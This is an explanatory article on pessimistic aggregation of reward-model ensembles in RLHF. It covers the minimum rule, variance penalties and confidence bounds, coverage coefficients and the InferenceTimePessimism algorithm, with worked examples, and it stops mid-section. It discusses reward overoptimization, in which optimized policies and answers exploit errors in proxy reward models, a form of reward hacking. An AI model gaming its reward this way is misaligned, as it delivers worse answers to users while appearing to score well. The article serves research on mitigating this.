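# What pessimistic aggregation of proxy rewards costs in true performance

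## What is pessimistic aggregation, and what counts as its cost?

Pessimistic aggregation combines several scores of the same answer into one score, which is below their average when the scores are uncertain. In practice, scores are usually treated as uncertain when they differ. The simplest method keeps only the lowest score. Developers of AI systems use pessimistic aggregation when they cannot directly measure the quality they want, such as the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply, and have to rely on learned scores that may be wrong.

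The same idea is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out. The recommended method is to subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system then avoids regions with little data "even if the true value in those regions might be high". The penalty therefore excludes some answers that score well because they are good, along with those that score well by mistake.

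### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward, written r*, is the quality developers want in an answer, such as the correctness of a proof or the usefulness of a reply to the person who asked. They usually can't compute it for the millions of answers a training run produces, so they use a proxy reward, a learned or hand-made score that stands in for r*.

The most common proxy is a reward model learned from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is typically also a language model, with an extra output that gives a single score for a prompt and an answer.

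Human judges rarely supply that number. They see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is a problem when scores from several models have to be put on the same scale.

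### Optimizing against the proxy

The two main ways to use a proxy are best-of-N and policy training. Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. Policy training changes the model itself by sampling answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives every possible answer a probability, so a language model is a policy.

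Both start from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before optimization. The standard measure of how far a new policy π has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

If the new policy gives an answer probability 0.2 and the reference policy gives it 0.02, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Policy training commonly subtracts a KL penalty, equal to β times this divergence, from the proxy reward. The penalty is largest for answers that the reference policy would almost never have produced. Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but the choice of N limits the divergence in a similar way. The standard formula for its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and only 8.4 for 12,500.

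Overoptimization occurs when optimization keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimized against those proxies. The score given by the 6-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

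A gold reward model is a large model that stands in for the true reward, and most experiments on pessimism depend on one. It makes "true reward" easy to measure, but using it means assuming that one network's scores are correct.

Noise alone can cause part of the effect. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Picking the highest proxy score then selects for both true reward and error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that under this model, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A decline requires something worse, such as errors with heavier tails or a type of answer on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

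How far a proxy can usefully be optimized also depends on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which supplied the comparisons used to train the proxy. It found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, doubling the useful KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. Collecting more data is therefore a slow way to raise the limit, which is part of the appeal of getting more out of existing scores.

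### Four rules, five scores

A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answer. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate how uncertain a learned reward is. Researchers make the members differ by training them from different random seeds, and sometimes on different resamples of the data. The members' scores should be close together where the data determine the score, but may spread out elsewhere, so researchers use the spread as the measure of uncertainty.

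In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe three of the rules in the table below. The plain average is not pessimistic. The minimum rule, which they call worst-case optimization (WCO), is pessimistic, as is the variance penalty, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) and which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. The table's last rule, the lower confidence bound, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. It is familiar from offline reinforcement learning, where λ controls the level of pessimism (*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, 2025).

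Suppose five reward models score answer A at 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2. The average m is 1.4. The differences from the average are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −1.2, and their squares add up to 2.0. Dividing by five gives a variance s² of 0.40, so the standard deviation s is 0.63. All five models score answer B, to the same prompt, at 1.3.

| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | m = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k | 1.40 | 1.30 |
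| Minimum rule | lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λs² | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | m − λs | 0.77 | 1.30 |

The average prefers A and the other three prefer B. Switching to B avoids a mistake if the score of 0.2 reflects a real flaw in A that the other four models missed. With the same scores, the switch is a loss if A is excellent and the fifth model fits answers of that type poorly.

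The rules differ in how conservative they are. The minimum rule ignores the four high scores, so A would do no better if they were all 5.0. Coste and colleagues count it as an advantage that this rule has no λ to tune, but they warn that such a conservative rule can reduce performance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the lowest reward over an ensemble. The variance penalty can be made as weak as one likes by lowering λ, and with λ below 0.25, A would have stayed ahead.

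It can also be harsher than the minimum. At λ = 5 answer A gets 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, well below the lowest score that any model gave it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why by treating the average, the minimum rule and the variance penalty as versions of one formula, a soft minimum:

soft minimum = −τ · log( average of exp(−Rᵢ / τ) )

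Here τ is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favors low scores. A very large τ gives the average, and as τ shrinks toward zero the formula turns into the minimum rule. If the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Five separate scores are not a normal distribution, so the two formulas give different results. For answer A with τ = 1, the soft minimum is 1.16 and the variance penalty gives 1.20. With τ = 0.1, they give 0.36 and −0.6. Hahami and colleagues remark that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores could justify a value below the lowest of them.

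The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the scores and how the variance is computed. Variance is in squared units, so doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the penalty. A λ of 0.5 may therefore be mild in one paper and severe in another. The lower confidence bound does not have this problem, because the standard deviation scales with the scores. Coste and colleagues compute the variance by dividing by k, as above, while Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1, which would raise A's variance from 0.40 to 0.50. With only five models, the estimate is rough either way, and Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71%.

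The minimum rule is also sensitive to each model's arbitrary zero point. If one of the five models scores everything three points lower than the others, the average still ranks the answers to a prompt the same way, because they all drop by the same amount. The minimum rule, however, in effect follows that one model. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore subtract an offset from each evaluator's scores and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data, before combining the scores.

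In statistics, a lower confidence bound is a value that the true quantity exceeds with a stated probability. Most ensemble scores called by that name have no such guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) is an exception, deriving a bound that is valid for large samples and using it for pessimistic best-of-N. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) presents an applied ranking system that scores by the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It describes this score as a conservative heuristic with no statistical guarantee, and notes that the score does not correct any bias shared by all ensemble members.

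That last limitation follows from algebra. If all five models overrate flattering answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if flattering answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two cases. A variance penalty depends only on the part of the error that differs between models, so it can penalize harmless disagreement and miss a shared mistake.

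### Gains, losses and their balance

The natural baseline for measuring the cost of pessimism is the average score of the same ensemble. Comparing a pessimistic ensemble with a single reward model mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of averaging, since averaging five models already cancels some of their individual errors. *OneTrans-GSR* acknowledges that its comparison of a single model with the ensemble does not isolate the effect of the disagreement penalty.

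So take one prompt and one list of candidate answers. Let the average score pick one answer and the pessimistic score pick another, possibly the same one, and define

D = true reward of the pessimistic pick − true reward of the pick by average score

D is positive where pessimism helped, negative where it hurt and zero where both rules chose alike. Averaging over prompts gives three quantities:

- Net effect = E[D]
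- Gross loss = E[max(−D, 0)]
- Avoided harm = E[max(D, 0)]

Every D is its positive part minus its negative part, so the net effect always equals avoided harm minus gross loss.

Suppose a developer runs pessimistic aggregation and plain averaging on 100 prompts. The two rules pick the same response on 60. The pessimistic pick's true reward is 0.4 higher on 25 and 0.3 lower on 15. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the avoided harm is 25 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.10, the gross loss is 15 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.045, and the net effect is +0.055. A developer choosing between the two rules should therefore take the pessimistic one. But the gross loss is still nearly half the avoided harm, and the users who sent those 15 prompts got worse answers than plain averaging would have given them.

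An experiment that reports only the mean true reward under each rule shows only the net gain of 0.055. A rule that changed the pick on 11 prompts and improved each by 0.5 would produce the same figure with no gross loss. That second rule has no losses to recover, whereas the first would gain another 0.045 if someone found a way to tell its 15 mistakes from its 25 rescues. The distinction matters most when the net effect is near zero, because pessimism could be having no effect or causing large gains and losses that cancel out.

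Trained policies are harder to compare because they do not choose from a shared list of answers. One can still define D for each prompt as the difference in expected true reward between the policy trained on pessimistic scores and the policy trained on average scores. The net effect means the same thing as before, but gross loss can come out too small because gains and losses among different answers to the same prompt cancel within D.

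### Two other yardsticks

Theoretical work mostly measures regret, which is how far the chosen answer falls short of the best available one, but papers define "available" differently. Afrin and Shihab compare the chosen answer with the best of the candidates drawn. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare expected true reward with that of a comparator policy, which may produce answers that were not drawn. If the reference policy gives a correct proof once in a thousand tries, 16 draws will miss it about 98% of the time, and the miss counts as regret only under the second definition. Huang and colleagues show that the lowest achievable regret of this second kind depends on the reward model's error and on a coverage coefficient, which measures how much likelier the comparator's answers are under the comparator than under the reference policy.

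Regret is a poor measure of the loss caused by pessimism alone. Suppose the best candidate has a true reward of 1.0, the average score picks an answer worth 0.7, and the pessimistic score picks one worth 0.4. The pessimistic pick has a regret of 0.6, but plain averaging would also have incurred 0.3 of that. Pessimism accounts for only the other 0.3, which equals −D. When both regrets are measured against the same benchmark, D is the average pick's regret minus the pessimistic pick's.

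Regret does bring out why theorists like pessimism, and what they pay for it. The argument in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022), restated for single answers, splits the regret into three parts:

r*(best) − r*(pick) = [r*(best) − score(best)] + [score(best) − score(pick)] + [score(pick) − r*(pick)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because the pick has the highest score. If the pessimistic score never exceeds the true reward, the last bracket cannot be positive either. Regret is then at most the amount by which the rule underrates the best answer. This bound does not depend on the size of the rule's errors on bad answers.

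The condition is hard to meet because, under the minimum rule, every answer needs at least one ensemble member that doesn't overrate it. A shared bias can make all the members overrate the same answer. The ceiling on regret can also be much higher than the actual regret. Suppose A from the table is the best answer, with a true reward of 1.5. The minimum rule scores it 0.2, so the ceiling is 1.3. But the rule picks B, which it scores 1.3. If the condition holds, B's true reward is at least 1.3, so the regret is at most 0.2. Severely underrating a good answer can therefore cause a large loss but doesn't always, since the loss also depends on the true reward of the answer picked instead.

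The remaining measure is how far a rule falls short of what it would achieve with the best-tuned degree of pessimism. If V(λ) is the average true reward that a rule with weight λ obtains, then V(0) is the result of plain averaging, and the net effect of λ is V(λ) − V(0). The shortfall is V(λ*) − V(λ), where λ* is the weight that does best. If the rule in the 100-prompt example used λ = 0.5, and the best weight was λ = 0.2 with a net effect of +0.07, then the developer's choice was better than no pessimism, but its net effect of +0.055 was 0.015 short of the best. Tuning would recover that 0.015 but probably not bring the gross loss to zero, because a single λ applies to every prompt, and the weight that does best on average can still be wrong for many of them.

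## How does a pessimistic score underrate a good but unfamiliar answer?

The models in an ensemble give the most similar scores to answers that resemble their training data, so a penalty on disagreement largely penalizes unfamiliarity. An excellent answer of a rare kind can be marked down as much as a poor answer of the same kind.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Coste and colleagues trained the five models in their ensemble on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer, which turns a language model's internal features into a score. Training pulls all five output layers toward similar scores where the data contain many relevant comparisons. With few such comparisons, each layer stays closer to its random starting values, which alone can make the scores differ.

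Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a formula for the uncertainty of a reward model's score. They treat the score as a weighted sum of the features in the model's last layer. If e is the list of features for one answer, its uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = εI + the sum of e eᵀ over all training answers

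The matrix M sums the features that occur in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that ensures M has an inverse. The factor b is the same for every answer. According to the theorem, the true reward differs from the estimated reward by at most U plus a constant, with a chosen probability. The proof assumes an infinitely wide neural network, so for real reward models U is a guide to the error but not a guaranteed bound.

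Suppose there are only two features, one for ordinary essays and one for answers written as a dialogue. The training data contain 100 essays and 3 dialogues, each with a value of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. With ε = 1, the diagonal entries of M are 101 for essays and 4 for dialogues. With b = 2, a new essay has an uncertainty of 2/√101, or about 0.2, and a new dialogue has an uncertainty of 2/√4, or 1.0.

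M does not depend on which answers the human judges preferred. Even if all three dialogues had won every comparison, the next dialogue would still be five times as uncertain as the next essay. Collecting 97 more dialogues would make the two equally uncertain, whether those dialogues were good or bad.

### How large the discount is

The minimum rule's discount is easy to calculate if the k scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each score is then m + σZ, where Z is a standard normal draw, so the lowest score is m plus σ times the lowest Z. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest of k draws is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. If c_k stands for that distance, then

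expected minimum = m − c_k σ, where c_k = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Now suppose the essay scores 1.0 on average with a spread of 0.2, and the dialogue scores 1.5 with a spread of 1.0. The expected minimum depends on the size of the ensemble:

| Number of models | c_k | Essay (familiar) | Dialogue (unfamiliar) |
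|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | −0.04 |

Plain averaging picks the dialogue, while the minimum rule typically picks the essay when there are three or more models, though results for individual ensembles will vary around these expected values.

Adding models therefore makes the minimum rule harsher. This is odd because, if the models' errors are independent, adding models also makes their average score more reliable. Going from three models to ten reduces the standard error of the dialogue's average score from 0.58 to 0.32. But the dialogue's expected minimum score falls from 0.65 to −0.04, only because ten draws give more chances of a very low score.

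The variance penalty does not grow with the number of models in this way. With the true variances, the dialogue scores 1.5 − λ and the essay 1.0 − 0.04λ, so the essay scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5/0.96, or about 0.52. Coste and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by k, which on average gives four-fifths of the true variance when k = 5 and so raises the threshold to about 0.65.

Applying the worst case to each answer separately adds more pessimism. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0 and 2 while another scores them 2 and 0. The lowest score for each answer is 0, so the policy's pessimistic average is 0, even though each model gives the policy an average of 1. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the worst plausible reward function for the policy as a whole, and prove this is less conservative than penalizing each answer for its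 own uncertainty. Their method's answers won 67% and lost 30% of comparisons with the per-answer penalty on a summarization dataset, and won 36% and lost 24.5% on a dialogue dataset. But their method also used reference answers, so milder pessimism may not explain the whole gap.

Whether choosing the essay is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. Suppose the ensemble is a calibrated posterior, meaning that, given the data, each answer's true reward follows the same distribution as its scores. The dialogue's expected true reward is then 1.5 and the essay's is 1.0, so switching to the essay loses 0.5 in expectation. If the two true rewards are independent, the essay is better about 31% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the switch avoids 0.20 of harm from bad dialogues but gives up 0.70 of reward from dialogues that are better than the essay.

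However, ensembles are hard to calibrate. Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real uncertainty about the reward. They add that standard Bradley–Terry training worsens calibration by recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same hard label.

### Why some discount is right

If the scores are noisy estimates rather than a calibrated posterior, taking the highest average at face value is also a mistake. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the alternative with the highest estimate should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate from any noisy proxy favors alternatives whose estimates are too high.

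The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three alternatives are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is zero plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. This equals c_3, because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high for the same reason that the lowest is too low.

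Real differences in quality weaken the winner's curse. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best alternative rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The problem is also common outside AI. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same upward bias in A/B tests, where companies launch the product changes that scored best in trials.

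Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It starts from a prior, which describes how true quality varies across alternatives before anyone scores them. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance V, and an estimate has normal noise with standard deviation s, then

adjusted estimate = estimate × V / (V + s²)

Shrinkage pulls every estimate toward zero, and noisy estimates the most. Suppose V = 1, an unfamiliar answer has an estimate of 1.3 with noise of 0.5, and a familiar answer has an estimate of 1.0 with noise of 0.2. Shrinkage gives the unfamiliar answer 1.04 and the familiar one 0.96, so the unfamiliar answer stays ahead. A lower confidence bound with a multiplier of 1.16, which matches the average discount of the minimum rule with five models, gives the unfamiliar answer 0.72 and the familiar one 0.77. Choosing by this bound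 therefore selects the familiar answer and loses 0.08 in expectation.

In this example, with the familiar answer fixed at 1.0, the unfamiliar answer is the better bet once its estimate passes about 1.20. Scoring with no discount picks the unfamiliar answer from 1.00 upward, including estimates below 1.20, where the familiar answer is the better bet. The lower confidence bound discounts too much. It requires an estimate of about 1.35, so it rejects the unfamiliar answer between about 1.20 and 1.35, even though it is the better bet there.

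The two corrections also move low scores in opposite directions. Shrinkage raises an estimate of −1.3 with noise of 0.5 to −1.04, because part of such a low score is probably due to noise. The lower confidence bound lowers it to −1.88. The difference rarely matters for best-of-N, which returns only the top answer, but policy training also uses the low scores.

The essay and the dialogue look different once shrinkage is an option, because the right adjustment depends on where the spread of the scores comes from. Their average scores are 1.0 and 1.5, and with the same prior there are at least three possibilities:

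| What the spread represents | Essay, adjusted | Dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| A calibrated posterior, which already includes the prior | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Independent errors, which partly cancel in the average of five models | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| The error of the average itself, because the models err together | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The minimum rule's choice of the essay is right only in the last case. That case is plausible because all five models learned about dialogues from the same three examples.

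The right choice also depends on the prior. If true quality varies less across candidates and V is 0.25, the estimates of 1.3 and 1.0 shrink to 0.65 and 0.86, and the familiar answer becomes the better one. When the candidates are all about equally good, a high but noisy score is mostly luck. According to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of alternatives.

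### Whether a disputed answer is bad or only new

Lowering an answer's score when its proxy rewards disagree is justified if, among answers with the same average score, those with more disagreement have lower true rewards. This is likely when optimization has favored answers that the proxy rewards overrate. It is much less clear when an answer is unusual only because the training data contains few like it.

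Some of the evidence supports the discount. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and tracked the gap between its scores and those of a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As the gap widened, the uncertainty U from the formula above also rose. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well. On the summarization dataset, it did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models. Even for U, the result does not prove that uncertain answers are worse. Overoptimization and unfamiliarity both tend to grow during training, so the gap and U could rise together even if, at any given point in training, uncertain answers were no worse than others with the same score.

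A small experiment with short stories suggests that unfamiliar answers are mixed in quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had a 7-billion-parameter language model write eight pairs of stories that differed in how predictable they were to another model. Four pairs came from ordinary sampling. In the other four, they raised the sampling temperature for one story, which makes unlikely words more common. This made the story less predictable than its partner in three pairs but more predictable in one, so the counts below go by measured predictability. The researchers then rated each story's coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

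Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The raters thought the more predictable story was better in six of the eight pairs. But the median scores were almost the same, at 4 for the less predictable stories and 3.75 for the others. One of the less predictable stories scored 4.5, and the raters judged it both better and more creative than its partner. This is weak evidence, because there were so few stories and the researchers were the only raters, but it shows how a penalty on unfamiliarity could be right on average and still reject some of the best answers.

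The pattern of disagreement may help to tell the cases apart. Answer A from the earlier table had scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2. Another answer with scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.6 would have the same average and variance, so the variance penalty would treat the two alike. One low score among high ones might mean that a single model detected a flaw, whereas one high score among low ones looks more like an answer that exploits an error in a single model. The minimum rule separates the two answers, but it gives 0.2 to A and 0.8 to the second, which is the wrong order if A is good and the second is an exploit.

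### Errors that all the models share

The minimum rule, like the variance penalty, discounts only the part of the error that differs between models. Let σ now be the standard deviation of each model's error, and ρ the share of the error variance that is common to all the models. The expected minimum becomes

expected minimum = m − c_k σ √(1 − ρ)

If σ is 1.0 for the dialogue and ρ is 0.75, the discount with five models is 0.58 instead of 1.16. The discount halves when a sensible correction would grow, since the shared part of the error doesn't cancel and the average is therefore less reliable.

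Shared errors of this kind are well documented. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the ones people chose, so every model trained on those choices can learn the same bias. The bias is hard to remove because length is sometimes a sign of quality. The same paper cites two corrections for length that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

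Models can also underrate the same answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favor familiar text. They model the reward as

learned reward = true usefulness + α · log π_ref(answer) + noise

π_ref is a base language model, with no preference training, and a positive α means that raters reward text to which the base model assigns high probability. To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, the more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

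This is probably the most direct evidence that raters undervalue unusual answers, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or better organized, and a developer may want to reward that. If so, part of α measures real usefulness.

To the extent that raters are biased toward conventional answers, more data will not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it. The models in an ensemble trained on unlimited data could therefore give identical scores and still underrate unusual answers. With limited data, the penalty for disagreement between models adds to the bias. Suppose the dialogue's true reward is 1.8 and the raters' taste for typical text lowers every model's score by 0.3. The average score is then 1.5, and taking the minimum of five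 models lowers it by another 1.16. Only the second deduction comes from pessimism, since plain averaging would also include the first.

Reward models may also favor the styles of particular language models. Using answers from 24 models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether rewards rise when an answer is more predictable to one language model than to a panel of others. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma families stood out, and their answers are also common in preference datasets. The paper suggests that reward models trained on these datasets may reward a recognizable style instead of quality.

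The effect appears weaker in studies of language models as judges, which differ from reward models but are also used by developers as proxies. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their training and asked each version which of two stories was better. Post-training, the steps that turn a base model into an assistant, made the models' own writing more predictable, but their estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. The data could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Differences in perplexity would then account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation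 in preferences.

Familiarity does not fully explain why judges favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of answers that each judge found least surprising. Judges still favored their own answers within that group, clearly on a coding benchmark but only slightly on a health benchmark.

None of these studies compares unusual and conventional answers that are known to be equally good overall. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build a set of such answers, but too many of the less predictable stories lost coherence. They suggest using a stronger writer, or human stories with human quality ratings.

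## Why does pessimism hold a policy to behaviour the data already cover?

Pessimism can replace an unfamiliar answer to a single prompt with a familiar one, and across a whole policy it limits how much probability can move from familiar answers to unfamiliar ones. This limit is appealing because, in the theory of offline reinforcement learning, it brings strong guarantees about behaviour that is common in the data, though almost none about other behaviour.

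### How well the data cover a policy

The coverage coefficient C measures how much a target policy π relies on answers that the reference policy rarely gives:

C = average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y) / π_ref(y)

If the two policies are identical, C is 1. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with an essay 15 times out of 16 and a dialogue the other time. A policy that writes only dialogues, in the same proportions as the reference policy's dialogues, is 16 times as likely to produce each one, so its C is 16. A policy that writes half essays and half dialogues has a C of about 4.3. If the reference policy produces a correct proof once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives that proof has a C of 1,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly, from 2.8 for the dialogue-only policy to 6.9 for the proof policy.

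Coverage matters because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about rare answers. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the reference policy's answers. Suppose ε = 0.02, so ε² = 0.0004. If the model is exactly right about essays and all of its error falls on dialogues, which make up one in 16 answers, the mean squared error on dialogues is 16 × 0.0004 = 0.0064, so a typical dialogue's score is off by 0.08. This is the worst case for C = 16, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error over any policy's answers to at most √(Cε²).

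No algorithm can fully escape this problem. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, Huang and colleagues construct a true reward, a reward model with error ε and a target policy with coverage coefficient at most C. In that construction, the algorithm's expected true reward falls short of the target policy's by at least

¼ · √(Cε²)

With C = 16 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.02. The bound also applies to algorithms without pessimism, so some of the regret against rare behaviour comes from the reward model's error and would remain under any rule the developer chose.

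### What a coverage guarantee promises

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes the guarantee that pessimistic algorithms typically achieve. The amount of data the algorithm needs to match a target policy depends only on that policy's C. The trained policy is then competitive with the best policy that the data cover well enough, and never much worse than the reference policy.

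Algorithms without pessimism typically need data that cover every policy they could choose. A single badly covered policy with an inflated score can make them choose the wrong policy, even if the data contain thousands of examples of good behaviour.

The guarantee is weak for policies that the data cover poorly. For the proof writer, with C = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, √(Cε²) is 0.63. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, an algorithm could come within 0.63 of the proof writer's true reward without ever producing the proof. The guarantee is that the algorithm will be competitive with any covered policy, so a developer who expects it to be competitive with the best policy is assuming that the data cover that policy.

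The minimum rule can also provide this kind of guarantee. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. The combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts them on a common scale. If four policies give dialogues a probability of 0.2 and the fifth gives them 0.001, the combined policy uses 0.001 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. When the numbers of prompts and answers are finite, the paper claims a guarantee that depends on the C of a single target policy. It also finds that the best ensemble is the smallest one that still ensures pessimism, which fits the earlier calculation that adding models makes the minimum rule harsher.

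### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces best-of-N and uses a single reward model rather than an ensemble. The parameter γ sets the degree of pessimism, and R_max is the highest possible reward.

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score each one.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(score − t, 0) / γ over the N answers equals 1.
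3. Give each answer the weight max(score − t, 0) / γ. This is how many times likelier the answer should be than it is under the reference policy. Answers that score below t get a weight of zero.
4. Draw fresh answers from the reference policy, one at a time. Accept an answer that scores above t with probability (score − t) / (R_max − t), and return the first accepted answer. If N draws go by without an acceptance, return one more draw whatever its score.

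Suppose the reference policy has only four answers, which it gives equally often, and their scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The algorithm then gives them the following probabilities, leaving aside the small chance that no draw is accepted:

| γ | Threshold t | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
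| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.60 |

If the scores are correct, pessimism does not lower true performance at γ = 0.05 but lowers it by 0.20 at γ = 0.5. As γ grows, the probabilities approach the reference policy's 25% each.

The resulting policy is the one that maximizes

average proxy reward − γ · (C − 1) / 2

where C is now the policy's own coverage coefficient. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. It charges more for rare answers than the KL divergence does, and a later section compares the two. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about anything the reference policy seldom says, without asking whether several models disagree about it.

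The penalty also caps the probability of each answer at roughly R_max/γ times its probability under the reference policy. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.005, an answer can become at most about 200 times as likely. If the reference policy gives an answer once in 10,000 tries, the new policy gives it at most about 2% of the time, no matter how good the answer is or how certain its estimated reward.

### The price of pessimism and the price of too little

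Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough draws, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism against any target policy is at most

√(Cε²) + γC + ε²/γ

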